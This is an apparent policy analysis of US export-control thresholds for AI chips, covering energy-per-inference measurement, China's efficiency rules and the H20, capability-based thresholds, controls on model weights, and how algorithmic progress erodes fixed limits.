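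A throughput limit does not cover small, efficient chips that a buyer can combine. If a 1-watt chip has one-hundredth the throughput of a 1,000-watt chip, a hundred of the small chips match the large one's output on 100 watts. Combining chips works well if each one holds the whole model and handles its own requests, as with a small image classifier, but it works badly for a 70-gigabyte language model, because 700 chips holding 100 megabytes each would have to exchange results for every token.

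Supporting parts also use power. If each small chip needed 9 watts for memory, networking and power conversion, its energy per inference would rise to 0.1 joules and it would lose its advantage. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in training, where one Llama 2 job run on 64 times as many accelerators took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy.

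### How MLPerf measures power

Tschand and colleagues describe the power-measurement rules that accompany the MLPerf speed tests and analyse 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. For throughput tests, MLPerf divides samples per second by watts to get samples per joule, the inverse of energy per inference.

The meter covers the whole system, which in a data centre means the servers and the network between them. Processors, memory and links are busy at different moments, so a reading from the accelerator alone would miss much of the energy. MLPerf does not yet count separate storage servers or central cooling. Leaving out central cooling favours liquid-cooled machines, because the measurement includes an air-cooled server's fans but not a building's pumps.

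The tests measure energy only while the system is running the workload. If the workload takes less than 60 seconds, the system repeats it until a minute has passed. For most inference tests, a separate computer starts the run and records readings from an approved power analyser. For the smallest devices, the chip signals the start and end of its work on an output pin. The host computer adds up the energy used in between and divides the total by the number of inferences.

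The MLPerf figure therefore leaves out idle power, which can matter a great deal. If a server draws 10 kilowatts under load and 3 when idle, and is busy half the time, its real energy per output is 30% higher than the MLPerf figure. Always-on sensors are an extreme case because they are often active less than 5% of the time, according to Tschand and colleagues.

Tschand and colleagues found that lowering arithmetic precision, within MLPerf's accuracy floor, raised energy efficiency by up to 70%. Software changes on comparable hardware improved it by up to 28% while reducing speed by less than 1%. Efficiency on two language models, GPT-J and Llama 2, improved more than 100-fold in about a year across successive MLPerf rounds, so a fixed limit in joules would have been useless within months.

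### Lasers, converters and host processors

The choice of boundary matters most for optical and analog hardware, whose makers can quote a very low energy figure for the multiplication alone. In 2025 the US company Lightmatter reported that its photonic processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The table shows how the processor's efficiency changes as more of the system is included, with the H100 for comparison.

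| What the figure includes | Photonic processor (trillion operations per joule) | H100 (trillion operations per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | 41 | – |
| Electrical power of the processor | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| The same, plus the supply to the lasers | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| The same, plus a 150-watt host | 0.28 | 1.16 |

The last two rows assume that the lasers turn a fifth of their electricity into light, that the 78 watts do not already include the lasers, and that each processor needs 150 watts of host computer. The photonic processor looks 29 times as efficient as the H100 when only the light is counted, but it is about a quarter as efficient when everything is included. The host lowers the smaller device's efficiency far more because the same 150 watts supports much less computing. These figures are still based on peak operations, and a figure per inference would also depend on how much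 of a model the optics can run.

Analog chips have a similar problem. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* warns that signal converters and calibration can cancel the energy savings at the system level, and that a chip gains little if only part of the model runs on its analog circuits. If those circuits cut the energy for 80% of the work by a factor of 100 and the rest stayed digital, total energy would fall less than fivefold. A good deal of a language model's work stays digital, including the steps that read the KV cache.

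In a spiking chip, the energy also depends on the data. According to the survey, these chips use very little energy when few neurons fire, but the energy needed to pass pulses between neurons rises with activity. The same chip could therefore appear much more efficient when processing video of an empty corridor than when processing video of a crowd.

| Device | Energy per inference | What the figure depends on |
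|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 4.4 joules per token for one user, 0.7 for seven | number of users |
| H20 | probably similar in decode, worse in prefill | length of prompts and answers |
| Groq, first generation | none for one chip on a large model | power of the hundreds of chips needed |
| Analog or optical multiplier | very low for the multiplication alone | converters, lasers and host |
| Spiking chip | very low if few neurons fire | activity in the test data |
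| Taalas | probably very low, with no weights to fetch | which model is built in |

### China's efficiency rules and the H20

China has used energy efficiency to decide which chips and servers its data centres should buy. *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the Chinese government's 2024 action plan for low-carbon data centres, calls for new large facilities to lower their power usage effectiveness (PUE) to 1.25 by the end of 2025, or 1.2 at national computing hubs. It also calls for new and expanded data centres to use servers that reach at least the "energy-saving" level of two standards. That is the middle of three levels in *关于发布《重点用能产品设备能效先进水平、节能水平和准入水平（2024年版）》的通知*, a 2024 notice from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. The plan's stated aims are to save energy and cut carbon emissions.

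One of the two standards, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 43630-2023* (2023), has applied since January 2025. It divides a server's performance score by the energy it uses, but the score has little to do with AI. In a draft of the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *服务器能效限定值及能效等级* (2023), the processor tests include encryption, compression and sorting, and testers must first remove any add-in accelerators. If the final version kept that step, a server with H20s would get its rating without them. The final standard also excludes servers that have only accelerators.

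The standard is more lenient towards older manufacturing methods. In the draft, a two-processor rack server needs a score of 45 for the middle grade if its CPUs are made on a process below 14 nanometres. It needs only 25 if the process is older, or if the factory did not use extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the chip-printing technology that export controls keep from Chinese factories. A regulator that wanted only to save electricity would have no reason to make that allowance.

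The H20 did not meet a separate set of strict Chinese efficiency requirements. Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China* summarises a March 2025 Financial Times report that the NDRC was advising companies to use chips that met these requirements in new and expanded data centres. For months, officials had privately discouraged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from buying the H20, but they did not enforce the rule strictly and sales stayed strong. Some companies avoided the rule by replacing older chips in existing data centres with H20s. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing's New Green Rules* (2025) adds that two Intel chips, the HL328 and HL388, also did not meet the requirements.

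Neither account gives the limit or its unit, and the result could depend on the unit. At its rated power of 400 watts, the H20 peaks at 0.74 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about a quarter of the H100's figure. A chip with reduced arithmetic and fast memory will inevitably score poorly on this measure. When generating tokens for a single user at rated power, however, the H20 would need 7 joules per token and the H100 nearly 15.

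Nvidia prepared changes that would have made the H20 comply, but TrendForce reports that they would have lowered its performance. Slowing the memory, for example, would save power without changing the operation count, so the chip would score better on operations per watt but perform worse at decode.

The Chinese rule keeps out inefficient chips, whereas an export control would hold back efficient ones. Saving electricity was probably not Beijing's only motive. In August 2025, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster called the H20 environmentally unfriendly and a security risk in the same article, according to The Star's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) reports that the following month, China's internet regulator simply told companies to cancel their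 orders for another Nvidia chip.

*China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (Semafor, 2025) described local subsidies of up to half the electricity bill for some large data centres that used domestic chips, which need more energy than Nvidia's. By August 2026, Beijing was licensing H200 imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

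US policymakers asked for energy data in the January 2026 rule and the June 2026 House amendment, but set no energy limit in either. BIS can calculate peak operations per watt from the peak power that licence applicants report. A control on efficient chips would conflict with Nvidia's argument, in its reply to the Financial Times, that export policy should let US firms offer the most energy-efficient products possible.

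### Wasting energy on purpose

An exporter can easily escape an efficiency threshold by making a machine waste energy, for example by raising a chip's voltage. The energy of each switching operation grows roughly with the square of the voltage, so about 12% more voltage would move a chip from 0.04 joules per inference to just above a 0.05-joule threshold. The buyer could lower the voltage again after delivery. The Chinese draft requires testers to use the default power settings, but the manufacturer chooses them.

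Batch size offers more room for manipulation. On the figures above, an H100 tested with one user would use 4.4 joules per token and escape a control on hardware that uses less than 1 joule, but it would use only 0.7 joules once the buyer served seven users. An exporter could also add inefficient power supplies or fans that always run at full speed. MLPerf measures the whole system so that companies can't leave out components to look efficient, but here that would let a seller add components to raise the measured energy. BIS could measure only the chip, but that would bring back the misleading figures for optical and analog devices.

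The meter is the easy part of verification. The Chinese standard requires an error of no more than 1%, annual calibration, and a direct connection between the mains supply and the server. ENERGY STAR (2023), the US government's efficiency label, sets similar conditions in its draft server test, including a room temperature of 20 to 30°C. But Tschand and colleagues report larger errors for very low-power devices plugged into the mains, and they consider conventional meters impractical for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Operators of large training systems instead use the machines' own sensors and may estimate the power of network switches.

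Testing unfamiliar hardware also requires software that runs on it. SPEC's *SERT® 2 Suite*, the program used for ENERGY STAR's server ratings, needed a new version in June 2024 to support three more platforms, including one built around an AMD accelerator. Adding support for an optical or spiking chip would probably take longer.

As with throughput, better software or a larger batch could reduce energy per inference below the figure from an honest test. An official could calculate a lower bound from the energy needed to read memory, such as the 1.9 joules per token for a single user of a 70-gigabyte model. That bound would fall as users were added, and it would not exist for a Taalas chip, which never reads its weights from memory.

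## Thresholds set on model capability

BIS could draw the control line at a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability such as a score on a science test. Joules, tokens per second and TPP describe machines, but the US government restricts AI chips because of what people can do with the models that run on them.

### Three rules under one name

The term can refer to three quite different rules. A running threshold would control hardware that can run a model of a given capability at a given speed. Nobody appears to have drafted one for exports, but it could read:

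> An exporter needs a licence for any system that can answer 10,000 GPQA Diamond questions an hour with 75% accuracy, using any publicly available model and software.

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Under a capability threshold, the tester may use whichever model reaches the required score on the least hardware, whereas a benchmark rule fixes the reference model.

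A training threshold would control hardware that can produce such a model within a given time. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, come closest to proposing one. The three Berkeley researchers want the US government to identify uses of AI that threaten public safety, set benchmarks for them and keep the benchmarks current. The government would then train models for those tasks on limited hardware, to estimate how far Chinese developers could get. Gupta and colleagues intend this as a way to monitor China, but a licensing rule could use the same idea:

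> An exporter needs a licence for any shipment that would let the buyer train from scratch, within 90 days, a model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond.

An official would have to convert this into a number of chips. If the training takes 10²⁵ operations and chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, the buyer needs about 3,250 H100s or 21,700 H20s. The words "from scratch" matter because a buyer who started from a published model might need only a few chips.

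A model control applies to the model, usually to its weights, not to hardware. BIS added one to the control list in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply specifically to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Those laws impose safety duties on developers and do not regulate exports.

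The two hardware rules give these results for the six test devices:

| Device | Running threshold | Training threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | depends on how many the buyer has and which models exist | about 3,250 chips |
| H20 | the same, with an advantage when answers are long | about 21,700 chips |
| Groq, first generation | hundreds of chips for a large model | probably never, since Groq built it for inference |
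| Analog or optical multiplier | only if noise leaves the score above 75% | probably never, since training needs frequent, precise changes to the weights |
| Spiking chip | only if someone converts a capable model | probably never at this scale |
| Taalas | depends on the built-in model | never |

### Why a hardware limit drifts

The argument for capability thresholds starts from the premise, which few people would dispute, that AI hardware does harm only through the models trained or run on it. It also assumes that better software and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given result. If both premises are true, a fixed TPP limit permits more capability every year, and BIS ends up allowing exports it meant to prevent.

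How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. A limit meant to prevent certain actors from ever gaining a dangerous ability comes closer to failing with every improvement in algorithms. A limit meant to keep American developers ahead is less affected if both sides adopt the same improvements, because a developer with ten times the hardware still has roughly ten times the effective computing power. BIS presumably has both aims, since its press release on the remote access rule mentioned both American leadership and uses that threaten national security (BIS, 2026).

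Data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, strongly support the premise about algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by the company's chief science officer, presents data that AI companies normally keep secret. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

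backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. A reply by Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. Kaplan also described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers spend it on experiments and synthetic data as well as on final training runs. Anthropic's figures therefore weaken limits on single training runs much more than limits on a country's total supply of chips.

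Better data also makes training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the number of H100s needed in the training example would fall from 3,250 to about 1,730 after one year and 920 after two.

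The true rate for large models may be higher. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a millionth of the 10²⁵ in the example, and many improvements help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. If real improvements behave like this, a developer limited to small runs gains less from published algorithms than one with a large cluster. Hardware limits would then remain more effective than progress at the leading companies suggests.

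### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Gupta and colleagues based their criticism of hardware limits on Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in November 2024. The model uses 52 billion of its weights for each token, and it matched or beat other open models of the time, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, on several benchmarks. Tencent stated in the project's documentation that it had trained the model on H20 chips, which Nvidia could then sell to China without a licence. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software had overcome the limits on hardware.

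They also searched Tencent's training code for evidence of the chips used. The code uses a communication library that works only on Nvidia GPUs, and it relies on bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100's generation. It also lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre products. This evidence fits the H20, A100 and H100 equally well, so the claim about the H20 depends on Tencent's own statement. Tencent had some reason to name a legal chip, although it had openly reported using A100s and H100s in other projects.

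Even if Tencent's statement is true, the conclusion goes too far. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which makes the export limit look almost ineffective. But the H20 has 15% of the H100's performance in dense 16-bit arithmetic, which matters most for training.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what the limit cost Tencent. The company reported training on about 7 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per active weight for each token:

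6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

At 40% of peak, finishing in 90 days would take about 4,700 H20s or 710 H100s. The real difference was probably smaller, because the H20's fast memory and links keep its slower arithmetic units busier. Tencent still needed several times as many chips, plus the servers and networking to connect them, so the limit made training more expensive but did not prevent it.

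The software methods that Gupta and colleagues describe, such as splitting a model across many chips and calculating with lower-precision numbers, help a developer with H20s make progress. But they also work on H100s, so they do not close the gap with a developer who has better chips. Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company could train a strong open model on permitted hardware in 2024, though we can learn little from it about how much further Tencent would have got with H100s.

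### What a thirteenfold fall in cost would do

The same progress that makes a fixed hardware limit too permissive makes a fixed capability limit cover more and more ordinary equipment. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the trend from 2023 and covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

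The decline probably does not come entirely from needing less hardware. If it did, a task that took 1,000 chips would take about 77 a year later and 6 after two years. Roodman and Bye describe the decline as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. On a logarithmic scale, this means that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves about 8.5-fold for everything else. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when a score is new to 4.7-fold two years later.

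| Yearly fall in chips needed | Chips at the start | After one year | After two years | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1,000 | 77 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 8.5-fold | 1,000 | 118 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 4.7-fold | 1,000 | 213 | 45 | 4.5 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a single chip would be able to do the task within five years. A gaming card with a third of the H100's TPP would be able to do it soon after, if the model fit in its memory. BIS would then have to require licenses for home computers or abandon the threshold.

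The example of a running threshold would have lasted even less time. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question in January 2025, so 10,000 questions would have cost $3,000. If chip time was the only expense and each chip cost $3 an hour, answering them all within an hour would have taken 1,000 chips. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, so one or two chips would have been enough on the same assumptions.

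These figures probably exaggerate the change in hardware. Roodman and Bye use prices, and they suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. An operator can also lower the cost per question by serving more users at once, without shrinking the smallest installation that can hold the model. But even if the hardware needed fell by a factor only a tenth as large as the 725-fold fall in price, the 1,000 chips would still have dropped to about 14.

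### A chip has no capability of its own

An exporter can look up a chip's TPP or memory bandwidth, but capability depends on the model, the software and the number of chips. A 200-gigabyte model is too large for one H100 but fits across three. Whether an H100 "can run" the model therefore depends on what else the buyer owns, which the exporter may not know.

A chip's control status can also change after it is made. If the Chinese company DeepSeek published a small model that reached the controlled score on a gaming card made by Nvidia, an American company, Nvidia would need a US licence under the example rule for its next shipment of those cards, even though it had not changed them.

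Self-classification would hardly work under such a rule. To ship without a licence, an exporter would have to show that no public model, running on any public software, could pass the test on its hardware. Unlike large chipmakers, small distributors could not employ people to keep searching for such a model.

A hard-wired chip like those from Taalas is the best candidate for an exception. The buyer cannot replace the model, so the exporter could test the chip once and print its score and speed on a datasheet. BIS could also define the rule without deciding how many operations the chip performs or what bandwidth its built-in weights have.

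The score would still depend on how the buyer used the chip. If the model solves a task in 5% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 100 independent attempts succeed 99.4% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A very fast chip makes 100 attempts practical, so the rule would have to specify how many attempts the test allows. It would also have to specify which other programs the model may use and, if the manufacturer lets buyers load small adjustments to the weights, cover those too. This seems manageable for one unusual product. But if the built-in model is already public, anyone can run it on other hardware, so a licence requirement would restrict only how quickly and cheaply a buyer could run it.

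### How to measure a model

All three rules need a way to measure capability, and leading AI companies disagree on how. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

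Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. 机器之心 reports the values for several OpenAI models, alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
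|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Loss would also be easy to manipulate. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to make it look worse without harming the finished product, such as changing how quickly the model learns near the end of pretraining. Customers do not pay for low loss, so raising it does the developer almost no harm. By contrast, a developer who wanted a lower score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse model or cheat on the test.

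A broad index has its own problems. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no interval scale, so each additional point on a benchmark does not necessarily represent the same improvement. A fixed threshold needs only a ranking, since an official only has to know whether a model is above or below it. The objection is more serious for rules that use a margin, such as one that allows sales to China of hardware for models "10% less capable" than the best American ones.

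Tests also stop being useful as models improve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the abilities that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Controls on the models themselves

When BIS added model weights to the control list, it based the threshold on the number of operations used in training rather than on tests of the model. The entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published them. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and models.

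The number of operations used to train a model is harder to check than a chip's TPP. An official can count the weights in a file but can't tell from them how much computing went into training, and so would have to rely on the developer's records. The file is also much easier to smuggle than a shipment of chips. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who gets the file can copy it without limit.

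BIS never applied entry 4E091 in practice. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied countries, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The interim final rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091.

Anthropic's disclosure two weeks later suggests that the entry would have missed much of what it was meant to cover, including most of the Claude models from 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish considers 10²⁶ too high to be the only threshold for regulation. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ for laws on large AI developers. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what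 models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

By then the government had already applied export controls to particular models. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and they became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

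The entry for weights would have been an awkward basis for the June action, because BIS had stopped enforcing it a year earlier and foreign customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. The action worked quickly, and the government could reverse it within three weeks, neither of which is possible with chips already abroad. But it worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Nobody can withdraw weights that a developer has published. An order against two models also gives other developers no number to compare their own models with.

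Gupta and colleagues doubt that the United States should control AI software at all. They give the example of a model that detects illegal fishing vessels and can find military ones equally well. They also cite *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. The court withdrew its 1999 opinion later that year when it agreed to rehear the case, which weakens the precedent. *Bernstein* also concerned source code, which people write and read, and a court might treat a list of a trillion model weights differently.

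### Reviewing hardware thresholds

Model capability could be more useful for setting hardware thresholds than for classifying individual chips. Exporters would still calculate TPP and look up bandwidth on datasheets. Once or twice a year, officials would find the smallest amount of hardware that can run or train models of concern, then decide whether to change the thresholds. A chipmaker could not lower its rating by writing poor software, and no product's classification would change between reviews.

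Officials could do the running test cheaply with rented chips and public models, but training tests cost much more. At $3 per chip-hour, using 3,250 H100s for 90 days costs about $21 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost ten times as much. An experiment the size of Patel and Han's takes about seven chip-hours per model, but officials would have to extrapolate its results a millionfold, which is risky given Davidson's point about scale.

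A review would also force the government to choose between its two aims. Suppose BIS had matched the November 2026 data-centre threshold of 12,000,000 TPP to one particular capability, and the hardware needed for it fell 13-fold a year. To keep covering the same capability, BIS would have to lower the threshold as follows:

| Date | Threshold (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 |
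| November 2027 | 923,000 | 58 |
| November 2028 | 71,000 | 4.5 |
| November 2029 | 5,500 | 0.3 |

The last figure is slightly more than the TPP of one RTX 4090 gaming card. BIS could keep lowering the hardware threshold this way for a year or two at most. If the government mainly wanted to preserve a lead, it could instead raise the capability line, for example to whatever the best models could do a year earlier. The hardware threshold might then stay about the same or even rise, as it would under the rolling threshold tied to Chinese chips.

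An automatic formula could not replace the review, because the rate of progress changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 adds that scores on the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. A formula based on loss would have lowered hardware thresholds abruptly in 2026, while one based on the index would have changed them much less.

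Frequent reviews would keep the thresholds closer to their purpose but make them harder for chip companies to plan for. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the hardware needed for a task falls 3.6-fold in six months, while designing a chip takes years. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its test results and announcing changes in advance, but this would give buyers time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024.
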